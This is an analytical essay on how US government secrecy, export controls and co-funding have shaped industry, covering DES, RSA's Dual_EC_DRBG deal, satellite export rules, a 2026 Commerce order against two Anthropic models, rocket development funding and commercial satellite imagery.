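The government published DES in full but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith writes that IBM, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the design rules because they would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many ciphers. He adds that publishing the attack would have reduced America's advantage over other countries.

The Senate summary supports this account. At a second workshop, in 1977, participants complained that they could not assess DES fully without IBM's design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had produced sensitive information and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this in public. Tuchman remembered the request as closer to an order. He told the writer Steven Levy that IBM had numbered its papers and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified. The encyclopedia article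 *Data Encryption Standard* quotes him as saying, "They said do it. So I did it." Unlike the patent secrecy orders of the Second World War, this arrangement left almost no public record.

Biham and Shamir began working on the attack in 1988. Their first paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), described how to break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. They broke the full 16 rounds two years later. Open research had gone without the idea for about 16 years, and Coppersmith confirmed IBM's earlier knowledge of it only after Biham and Shamir had rediscovered it.

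Civilian cryptographers designed a number of ciphers in those years without knowing about the attack. Biham and Shamir broke FEAL-8, from the Japanese company NTT, with about 128 chosen messages. They broke a 16-round version of Khafre, by the American cryptographer Ralph Merkle, in about an hour on a personal computer. The most telling case is GDES, a modification of DES that its designer thought would be faster and just as secure. They broke it with six encryptions in less than a fifth of a second. A designer who knew the reasons behind DES's structure would probably not have made that change.

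It is hard to say how much the secrecy harmed people who used ciphers vulnerable to the attack, because any government exploiting it had good reason to keep quiet. But even if nobody exploited it, the secrecy left civilians relying on vulnerable ciphers. The attack was valuable to the NSA because it worked against other people's ciphers, including those.

Coppersmith gives only national security as the reason IBM hid a general method of attack. IBM might have kept its design notes from competitors anyway, but that would not explain hiding the attack. The best comparison is with Diffie and Hellman, who had no access to classified work. In 1976 they published public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, the NSA regarded the technique as classified, but it was already public. The comparison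 is imperfect because professors have stronger reasons to publish than companies do, but it suggests that IBM kept the attack secret because of its relationship with the agency.

The agency's effect on university research was less direct. The Senate staff found no harassment of scientists, but they did find that vague federal rules on cryptography, including ITAR, created uncertainty that discouraged scholarly work. But DES also gave outsiders a serious cipher to study. George and Schneier both credit it with helping to create the academic field, whose researchers eventually found the attack independently.

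### RSA's $10 million contract

RSA would have seemed an unlikely partner for the NSA because in the 1990s it led a campaign against the Clipper Chip, which the government planned to put in phones and computers so that officials with a warrant could get past encryption. Large technology companies built RSA's tools, including a kit for software developers called BSafe, into their own products.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't have to search through all the possible keys, so a longer key adds little protection. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator developed inside the NSA, used two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knew a secret number linking the points could work out the generator's internal state from a small sample of its output and predict what came next.

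In 2007, researchers from Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points might have kept the secret number, but they could not show that the NSA had done so. The evidence became much stronger in 2013, when the New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, then judged it "fairly certain" that the back door existed.

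In December 2013, Reuters (2013) reported that RSA had accepted $10 million in a secret contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in BSafe. Developers could choose another generator, but those who kept the default would get the NSA's. Reuters relied on two sources familiar with the contract, which has not become public.

The NSA's payment equaled about 3 percent of RSA's revenue in 2005, but more than a third of what the company earned from BSafe and its other developer tools. Former employees told Reuters that business leaders had handled the deal and that most of the laboratory staff who once worked closely on BSafe had left. The IBM staff who dealt with the NSA understood the mathematics, but RSA may have had nobody involved in the deal who knew enough to ask why the agency cared so much about a default setting.

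The deal also helped the NSA argue for the generator's approval by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). RSA adopted the generator before NIST had approved it, and an official told Reuters that the NSA then cited the generator's early use inside the government as a reason to approve it.

RSA (2013) denied that it had entered a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed, or had ever made a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". It said it had made the generator its default in 2004, when the industry trusted the NSA, and had relied on NIST's judgment after the warnings in 2007. Art Coviello, RSA's chairman, later said that the company's work with the NSA had been "a matter of public record for nearly a decade", according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014).

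EFF, a digital rights group, called RSA's statement a "non-denial" because the company did not dispute taking the money. But RSA may well be telling the truth about what it knew. Several people Reuters interviewed said government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as an advance in security, and Princeton CITP also thought RSA had probably not known about the flaw when it signed.

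Reuters did not date the contract, but the revenue figures it reported would fit 2006, two years after RSA says it chose the default. If so, the NSA may have paid RSA to keep a setting the company had already chosen.

RSA's conduct after 2007 is harder to defend. NIST had approved Dual_EC_DRBG as one of several options but never recommended it as a default, so RSA's reliance on NIST explains why it still offered the generator but not why it kept it as the default. The generator was also much slower than the alternatives. Princeton CITP knew of no other major supplier that had made it the default, and most of the field avoided it once the warnings appeared. RSA kept it as the default until September 2013, when NIST told people to stop using it.

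## Export controls on communications satellites and on AI models

The NSA could influence IBM and RSA because both companies chose to work with it, but export controls bind American companies whether or not they have a defense contract. A firm that sells only to civilians can still lose the right to ship a product abroad or to discuss it with a foreign engineer.

The two main sets of export rules are ITAR, run by the State Department, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department. ITAR covers items on the State Department's US Munitions List. The EAR cover most other goods and technology, including products with both civilian and military uses. ITAR is stricter, and an item on its list stays controlled even if the buyer is a television company. From 1999 to 2014, that list included ordinary communications satellites. It has not included commercial AI models,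 but in June 2026 Commerce used the EAR to make Anthropic withdraw two of them.

### Two failed launches in China

American satellite makers often used Chinese rockets in the 1990s because they were cheap. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Apstar-2, which Hughes had built for a Hong Kong operator. In February 1996 another Long March crashed seconds after liftoff with Intelsat 708, a satellite from Space Systems/Loral. The Chinese government said the crash killed six people.

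Both manufacturers helped work out what had gone wrong. Hughes blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite on the way up, and discussed its findings with Chinese engineers. Commerce had approved the discussions, but the State Department later held that Hughes had needed a license from State. After the 1996 crash, insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover the next launch, and Loral led a committee of Western engineers. The Chinese had traced the crash to one part of the rocket's guidance platform. The committee doubted this and suggested more tests, and the Chinese eventually found the fault in a different part. Loral sent the committee's report to China before the State Department had reviewed it.

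The engineers saw this as safety work on a rocket that had just killed people, but rockets and ballistic missiles use similar guidance, and methods for diagnosing failures in one can be applied to the other. A House select committee under Christopher Cox concluded that Hughes and Loral had passed on know-how without the required licenses, and that this know-how had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help China's missiles. The committee also reported that nobody had recovered the encryption boards from the wreck of Intelsat 708.

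Scholars at Stanford criticized the Cox report later in 1999 for factual errors and for conclusions that went beyond its evidence. Long March rockets did go on to fly for more than a decade without a failure, but Chinese engineers had also tightened their own quality control after 1996, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from American advice. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. Both cases involved work for civilian satellite operators, not the Pentagon.

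In 1996, President Clinton moved export control of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Congress returned it to State in a law of October 1998, before the Cox committee had finished its work. The change took effect on March 15, 1999, and the public version of the Cox report came out two months later.

### What a license covered

Besides hardware and technical data, ITAR controls "defense services", which include helping a foreigner to design, build, operate or repair a listed item. A conversation can count as a defense service. An American engineer who wanted to explain to a French customer how a satellite would attach to its rocket first needed a technical assistance agreement. This was a contract, approved by the State Department, that named the parties, the countries and the subjects they could discuss. If the customer asked about another subject,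 the engineer could not answer, and the company had to apply for an amendment.

Congress put extra conditions on launches in countries such as China. Pentagon monitors attended technical meetings at the company's expense, and investigating a failed launch required a separate license, so the heaviest controls fell on discussions meant to find out why a machine failed. Insurers in London also had trouble getting the technical details they needed to price a risk.

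### Lost sales and "ITAR-free" satellites

By common industry counts, American companies built roughly three quarters of the world's commercial communications satellites in the late 1990s and about half or fewer by the mid-2000s. Estimates depend on the years compared and on whether one counts satellites or revenue.

In a 2007 survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department, space companies attributed about $2.4 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR. They put the cost of compliance at about $49 million a year, so the sales they thought they had lost each year were worth about 12 times as much. In a later Commerce survey, published in 2014, respondents estimated their losses from export controls at between $1 billion and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. Both surveys covered the whole space industry and relied on companies' own estimates. A company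 seldom knows exactly why a foreign customer chose a rival, and these companies wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to overstate their losses.

Better evidence comes from what foreign manufacturers did. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without ITAR-controlled American parts and marketed it as "ITAR-free". Customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket without American approval, and several did. A general slump in the satellite business would not have led a manufacturer to avoid American parts. But the effort was smaller and less successful than the slogan suggests. The State Department found that some American parts in these satellites did need licenses, and Thales dropped the line around 2013.

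The American satellite industry had problems besides export controls. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt five months after the 1999 rules took effect, and the telecommunications crash that followed cut orders everywhere. European manufacturers merged, with government support, into stronger competitors. The late 1990s had also been an unusually good time for American companies, which were building dozens of satellites for Iridium and its rival Globalstar. ITAR probably worsened the loss of market share, but the surveys cannot show that it caused most of the loss.

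The case for controlling satellite exports was strongest for China and much weaker for other countries. After 1999 a company needed State Department permission to discuss a television satellite with a Canadian or British customer, although neither country was a missile threat. In 2012 the State and Defense Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could move to the Commerce Department's control list without harming national security. Congress agreed, and the change took effect in November 2014. Satellites with sensitive military features stayed under ITAR, and the ban on exports to China remained.

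### The 2025 rule on model weights

The first attempt to control AI models as exports was a January 2025 rule, issued a week before President Biden left office. It covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, about twice as many as the most advanced models of the time had used. A developer would need a license to send such weights to any country, but companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners could receive them without one if they met security requirements and kept the weights out of certain countries. The Commerce Department would normally refuse a license for companies based anywhere else.

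The rule let permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries work with the weights whatever their nationality, apparently to accommodate research staff. It also exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and closed models no better than the best open one. A developer could therefore avoid the rule entirely by publishing its model's weights. There was little point in requiring a license for something that foreigners could already download.

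Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it formally later. The rule's text therefore shows how a license requirement might exempt foreign employees, but it provides no evidence of how such a requirement affects AI research.

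### Early access for the government

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the NSA a part in deciding how developers release their models. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, has the agency's director use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get access, and the public release may come later.

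The order is voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still warns that officials may ask companies that take part more probing questions about how they built a model, what data they used and what their own attack tests found. The test is also classified, much as the design criteria of DES were kept secret. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could end up planning a release around a test it has only partly seen.

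The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to models during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

### The order to Anthropic

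On June 12, ten days after the president disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed it on one company, Anthropic, in a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the company faced criminal charges if it disobeyed. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

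Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never enforced export controls on access to a model. Commerce's power to do this did not come from a contract. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and losing the government's business did not free the company from export law.

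The law probably did not reach as far as the letter did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the question. Under the EAR, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic handle the weights probably counts as releasing technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the bureau itself explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

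Commerce could reply that a customer can extract some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. But the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. This argument fits the government's worry better, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

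In the letter, Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries including Russia and China, but the order applied equally to a British schoolteacher and to foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices. A customer sued on June 23.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any workaround. Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others before the launch. It remains unclear how serious the fault was, because the letter gave no technical details.

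Some people saw the order as part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Secretary Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. That selectivity is better evidence of a grudge than Hegseth's reaction, but it does not show that the Pentagon asked for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

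The ban lasted less than three weeks. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported a partial release on June 26. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

OpenAI received no public order of this kind, but on June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration cleared a broad release on July 8, and argues that the action against Anthropic had made the voluntary system compulsory in practice. The center is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI might have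 agreed to a 12-day delay anyway. But OpenAI said the government had asked for the delay, and any company answering such a request would have had Anthropic's experience in mind.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system. Four months after the executive order, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

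### If ITAR-style rules applied to models

The June order was sudden and broad, but it controlled only two models and lasted 19 days. ITAR-style rules would be permanent and would cover technical data and advice as well as the product.

Export controls on AI models would affect foreign staff first. Foreign employees without permanent residence or refugee status would need authorization to handle the weights or detailed technical information about the model. The EAR treat a release to a foreigner as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, but ITAR also counts countries where the person used to be a citizen. Under ITAR, a researcher who was born in China and is now Canadian could be treated as Chinese, and the State Department normally refuses licenses for China. Companies would have to split teams by nationality or stop hiring many of the people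 they now compete for. Some of the employees who built Anthropic's restricted models are foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Rozenshtein points out that a ban could exclude the researchers needed to fix a dangerous fault. Satellite makers also needed permission to discuss a failure with the people best placed to explain it.

Export controls on AI models would also make outside safety testing harder. Britain's AI Security Institute would need a license or an exemption to examine a controlled model in depth, and American engineers might need approval to advise a foreign laboratory on its safeguards.

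The effect on publication would depend on the level of detail. ITAR does not control general descriptions of what a product does, so a developer could probably still publish a summary of a model's abilities and test results. A paper with enough detail to reproduce the model, or to remove its safeguards, would be riskier. ITAR excludes fundamental research, but the exclusion is written for universities, and a company laboratory could not count on it. Publishing weights would be the hardest case. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so a useful license requirement would have to apply beforehand. Requiring government permission to publish would raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*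 whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include protections for speech.

Release dates would depend partly on State Department approval. A satellite maker could fit licensing into a project that took years, but AI developers release new models every few months and update them in between. If each substantial update needed a new approval, a company would have a reason to hold changes, including safety fixes, and submit them together. Delays would also conflict with the Pentagon's wish to have new models within 30 days of their public release.

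Foreign customers who suddenly lost access to an American AI model would have more alternatives than satellite buyers had in 1999, and would not have to wait for someone to design an ITAR-free one. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 and for most of it by 2026, according to an essay in Lawfare. The essay's suggestion that American chip controls sped up this shift is hard to prove, because the Chinese models are also cheap and have improved a great deal.

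## Shared funding of rockets and imaging satellites

Unlike export controls, which only restrict a company, co-funding brings it money, but usually gives the government some say in the design. The US military has helped pay for new rockets this way since 1998, and for imaging satellites since 2003. The companies expected to earn back their own share from civilian customers, but in both industries those customers bought less than expected.

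### The Delta IV and the Atlas V

In the mid-1990s the Air Force wanted to replace its expensive older rockets and planned to choose one company to build the new ones. Forecasters then predicted a boom in commercial satellites, so the Air Force decided that the market could support two companies. In October 1998 it gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each, under other transaction agreements, to help develop the Delta IV and the Atlas V. Each company had to pay the rest of its development costs, which exceeded the government's share. The Air Force also ordered 28 launches for about $2 billion.

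In return for its funding, the US government wanted rockets that could carry everything the military launched, including spy satellites much heavier than any commercial one. Boeing built the Delta IV Heavy to do this by joining three first stages side by side. The Heavy flew 16 times between 2004 and 2024, always for the US government. The smaller versions carried a private operator's satellite only once, on the first Delta IV flight in 2002.

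By then the telecommunications crash had ended the boom, and European and Russian rockets were winning much of the remaining business. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed combined their rocket operations in a joint company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Air Force began paying ULA's fixed costs as well as its launch prices, and by the early 2010s these payments came to roughly $1 billion a year. The Air Force had hoped commercial customers would pay much of the cost of its rockets, but it ended up paying most of it itself.

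### Who paid for Raptor

The Atlas V rocket used a Russian engine, the RD-180. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress told the Pentagon to develop an American replacement, and in early 2016 the Air Force signed four engine agreements. According to the Department of War contract notice for SpaceX, officials chose an other transaction agreement "to leverage on-going investment by industry". SpaceX's agreement covered Raptor, a methane-fueled engine. Orbital ATK's covered solid-fuel motors and part of an engine made by Blue Origin.

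| Company | Government share at signing ($ million) | Company share at signing ($ million) | Government share with all options ($ million) | Company share with all options ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 33.7 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 122.8 |
| Orbital ATK | 46.9 | 31.1 | 180.2 | 124.8 |

Under their Air Force rocket propulsion contracts, SpaceX put in two dollars for every dollar from the government, while Orbital ATK put in about 70 cents. Via Satellite's *SpaceX and Orbital ATK Receive Air Force Rocket Propulsion System Contracts* (2016) says each agreement's value depended on the company's proposal. A company that offers two thirds of the money probably wants the engine regardless of what the Air Force decides.

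The options gave the Air Force some control, since it could look at the early work before paying for more. Congress had also required that the new engine be American, meet the military's needs, be ready by 2019 and be available to every American launch company. The Air Force was evidently satisfied with the early work on Raptor. *Air Force Adds More Than $40 Million to SpaceX Engine Contract* reports a further payment of $40.8 million in October 2017, which brought the total to at least $74.4 million, more than the original maximum.

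SpaceX had been discussing its Raptor engine publicly since 2012 and was testing parts by 2014. The Air Force, which helped fund the engine, wanted a version for the upper stage of SpaceX's Falcon rockets. SpaceX never flew that version and instead used Raptor in Starship, the much larger rocket that its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to send to Mars. No other launch company has flown the engine. Musk expected to spend about $2 billion on Starship in 2023 alone, so the Air Force's money can have sped up Raptor's development only a little.

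Aerojet Rocketdyne's AR1 followed the government's wishes much more closely. The company designed it to replace the RD-180, and SatNews' *Rocket Propulsion Systems Contracts Awarded By USAF's Space and Missile Systems Center* (2016) reports an initial government investment of $115.3 million, the largest of the four. ULA, the obvious customer, had received $46.6 million of its own, mostly for a new rocket using Blue Origin's BE-4 engine. It formally chose the BE-4 in 2018, and the AR1 never flew.

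### What happened when the money stopped

In October 2018 the Air Force shifted its funding from engines to whole rockets. It offered ULA up to $967 million for Vulcan, Northrop Grumman (which had bought Orbital ATK) up to $792 million for OmegA, and Blue Origin up to $500 million for New Glenn. SpaceX received no award because the Air Force thought its proposal to use Starship for the heaviest payloads was too risky. SpaceX sued and lost.

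Two years later the Air Force chose ULA and SpaceX for its next set of launches and ended its development agreements with Northrop and Blue Origin. Northrop canceled OmegA within weeks. Blue Origin kept working on New Glenn with Bezos's money and first launched it in January 2025. SpaceX continued developing Starship, and NASA later paid it to develop a version to land on the Moon.

OmegA and New Glenn are unusually good evidence of what co-funding does, because the military money ended while both rockets were still being developed. OmegA had little purpose without military launches, but New Glenn had commercial customers and an owner, Jeff Bezos, who wanted to build it anyway. A company with the same plans but without Bezos's fortune might have had to give up.

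In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over military launches, divided about $13.7 billion of future work among SpaceX ($5.9 billion), ULA ($5.4 billion) and Blue Origin ($2.4 billion). These awards pay for launches rather than a share of development costs. SpaceX, which won the largest award, had received none of the development funding awarded in 2018.

### Military requirements and SpaceX's own plans

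To win this work, SpaceX had to be able to deliver some military satellites straight to an orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, which requires the rocket's upper stage to coast for hours and then restart. Commercial communications satellites usually leave the rocket in a low or elongated orbit and climb the rest of the way with their own engines. SpaceX also needed a taller nose cone for some spy satellites and a way to keep some upright while workers attach them to the rocket. It normally attaches satellites with the rocket lying on its side in a hangar, which is quicker.

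In 2016 the Air Force agreed to pay SpaceX $83 million to launch a GPS satellite, ending United Launch Alliance's monopoly on military space launches, according to Reuters' *SpaceX Breaks Boeing Lockheed Monopoly on Military Space Launches* (2016). In 2020 it agreed to pay $316 million for a single launch, a price that SpaceX said included a taller nose cone and equipment for loading satellites vertically. The military was paying for additions that most of SpaceX's customers did not need, and SpaceX could keep its ordinary rocket largely unchanged.

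SpaceX pursued reusable rockets on its own initiative, and the military was slow to accept them. SpaceX landed a first stage in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. But when it launched its first GPS satellite for the Air Force, in December 2018, the mission's requirements left no fuel for a landing. The military did not launch a GPS satellite on a used first stage until June 2021. SpaceX wanted reuse because it made launches cheaper, above all for Starlink, its network of thousands of internet satellites, which now accounts for most of its launches.

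The Air Force had more influence over how SpaceX checked its work. Before SpaceX could carry important military satellites, Air Force engineers spent about two years examining the Falcon 9's design, manufacturing and flight record. The Air Force had a lot of experience with launches and good reason to be careful, because a military satellite can cost far more than the rocket. But a review led by Larry Welch, a retired general, concluded in 2015 that the Air Force was trying to make a commercial rocket fit established government practices, and might lose the advantages of buying a commercial one.

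A military requirement changes a design most when the company cannot keep it separate from the rest of the product. SpaceX could build a loading tower for the few satellites that needed it, but Boeing had to design the Delta IV from the start so that three first stages could fly together. The company's other potential customers also matter. Aerojet Rocketdyne had almost no other buyers for the AR1, so it had little reason to depart from what the government wanted.

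### Starshield

SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has a military product line that grew out of a civilian one. It announced its satellite internet plans in 2015 and began launching Starlink satellites in large numbers in 2019. The Air Force had agreed in 2018 to pay $28.7 million for tests of the service with military users, a small fraction of the billions the network cost. In 2020, another Pentagon agency ordered four missile-tracking satellites based on the Starlink design for $149 million.

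In December 2022 SpaceX named its government satellite business Starshield. It offers communications with stronger encryption, imaging satellites, and room on board for customers' instruments. Press reports in 2024 described a $1.8 billion contract, signed in 2021, to build hundreds of satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the Pentagon agency that runs America's spy satellites. The NRO began launching a large new satellite network in May 2024. It has announced the launches but does not publish what the satellites can see.

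Military orders for integrated circuits paid for the early production that made chips cheap enough for civilians. Starshield, by contrast, let the military benefit from what SpaceX had already learned by building satellites in quantity for civilian customers. Government money did not create the basic satellite or the factory, but it probably changed the direction of some research, because home internet customers do not need missile sensors.

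Making Starshield a separate product also let SpaceX treat civilian and government customers differently. In 2023, after a dispute over his refusal to extend Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea, Musk said that Starlink should be a civilian network and that the US government would own and control Starshield. The separation was less clear in practice, since Ukraine's army depended on Starlink throughout the war.

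### The government as main customer for satellite pictures

Government money mattered more in imaging because imaging companies had fewer other customers. In the early 2000s, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes pictures and maps for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, wanted sharper commercial images than it could buy. Through its NextView program, it signed agreements worth about $500 million each with DigitalGlobe in 2003 and ORBIMAGE in 2004. The companies would own the satellites, and the agency promised to buy images for years. It paid part of the money before launch, including nearly half the cost of ORBIMAGE's satellite, GeoEye-1.

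The agency's NextView awards in effect decided which companies would survive. ORBIMAGE had only just come out of bankruptcy and probably could not have built GeoEye-1 so soon without this money. Space Imaging, which had launched the first high-resolution commercial satellite, Ikonos, in 1999, did not win a NextView agreement. ORBIMAGE bought it in 2006, and the combined company took the name GeoEye.

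Defense funding may also have affected what the companies built. DigitalGlobe's NextView satellite, WorldView-1, launched in 2007 and took only black-and-white pictures. These are good for counting vehicles or spotting new buildings, which intelligence analysts often want to do, but many civilian customers wanted color. DigitalGlobe added color with its next satellite, WorldView-2. Civilians still benefited from NextView. Google used pictures from GeoEye-1 in its online maps, and that satellite might not have been built without the program's money.

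In 2010 the NGA replaced NextView with EnhancedView, a pair of ten-year contracts worth up to $3.55 billion for DigitalGlobe and $3.8 billion for GeoEye. GeoEye's contract included up to $337 million towards a new satellite, GeoEye-2. But the contracts would continue only if the agency renewed them every year, and more than half of each company's revenue came from the US government.

When the Pentagon's budget shrank in 2012, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency kept up its payments to DigitalGlobe but told GeoEye that it would fund only part of the next year and would not pay the rest of its share of the GeoEye-2 satellite. These were the two American companies selling the sharpest satellite images, and the cut led GeoEye to agree to a takeover by DigitalGlobe a month later. The merged company had more satellites than it needed, so it put GeoEye-2 into storage and launched it only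 in 2016, under the name WorldView-4.

DigitalGlobe later became part of Maxar, whose imaging business is now called Vantor and still depends on the same kind of contract. According to Defense One (2025), the NRO is spending nearly $4 billion over ten years on commercial images, with more going to Maxar than to BlackSky or Planet Labs. When the White House proposed cutting this spending by 30 percent, a congressional staff member said the cut could be "catastrophic" for Maxar. A House committee then voted to restore the money, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025).

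### Limits on sharpness and release

The government also limits what these companies may sell to other customers. Since 1992, every American operator of imaging satellites has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department. For years, the licenses reserved the sharpest images for the government. The GeoEye-1 satellite could take images in which each pixel covered a square of ground 41 centimeters across, but GeoEye had to blur them to 50 centimeters for other customers. A 1996 law set a stricter limit for images of Israel, which stayed at about two meters until 2020.

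Foreign satellites gradually weakened the case for these limits. In 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to let DigitalGlobe sell images as sharp as 25 centimeters, and in 2020 it loosened the rules further. *Eyes Wide Open*, a policy paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that the government keep rules that let American companies sell the best images in the world, and that it buy more of those images.

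The licenses also let the government order a company to withhold images for national security, a power called shutter control. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The purchase avoided a legal fight, but it would be much harder to repeat now that several companies and countries have such satellites.

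### Pictures of the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases around the Gulf. On March 6, Planet Labs, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying its new pictures of the region by four days. On March 11 it extended the delay to two weeks and expanded it to cover all of Iran and nearby allied bases, saying it wanted to keep Iran from using the images to choose targets. Planet had consulted experts inside and outside the government, but a spokesperson told The Spokesman-Review that the change was "Planet's decision" and that no government had required it (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

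The next step did follow a government request. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reported on April 4 that Planet would hold back images taken since March 9 until the war ended. Planet told customers that the government had asked all providers to do this voluntarily. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

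Vantor said nobody in the government had contacted it. It had restricted who could order or buy images of parts of the Middle East, under a policy it said was years old. In March it promised not to delay the images it gave journalists through its news program, though it had never given them images of American or allied forces. Columbia Journalism Review found that Vantor's occasional public releases of images from the Gulf stopped within days of a blog post it published in early March. Planet's and Vantor's accounts of whom the government asked conflict, unless officials left Vantor out because it was already doing what they wanted.

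None of this shows a formal order, and no published contract term explains what Planet did. The first delays look like a reasonable choice for a company that did not want its pictures to help kill people. The indefinite hold is harder to attribute to Planet's judgment alone, because Planet had thought two weeks was long enough until the government, which licenses its satellites and buys its images, asked for a longer delay. OpenAI was in a similar position when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6 that June.

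Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and guessed that what the pictures had revealed embarrassed officials. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial images to show that the United States had probably struck an Iranian school, killing 175 people. Week-old pictures are little help in hitting anything that moves, which supports Lair's point about targeting, but they could still help Iran find buildings it had missed. There is no evidence that Iran used American companies' images. It had its own, and news organizations reported that it also got targeting data from Russia and images from China.

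Journalists and researchers partly worked around Planet's restrictions. The Washington Post checked pictures released by Iran against older Planet images and blurrier European ones, and found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. Others bought images from Airbus in France. Airbus would not discuss its policy for the region, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the restrictions came more from American companies' ties to Washington than from an industry-wide rule.

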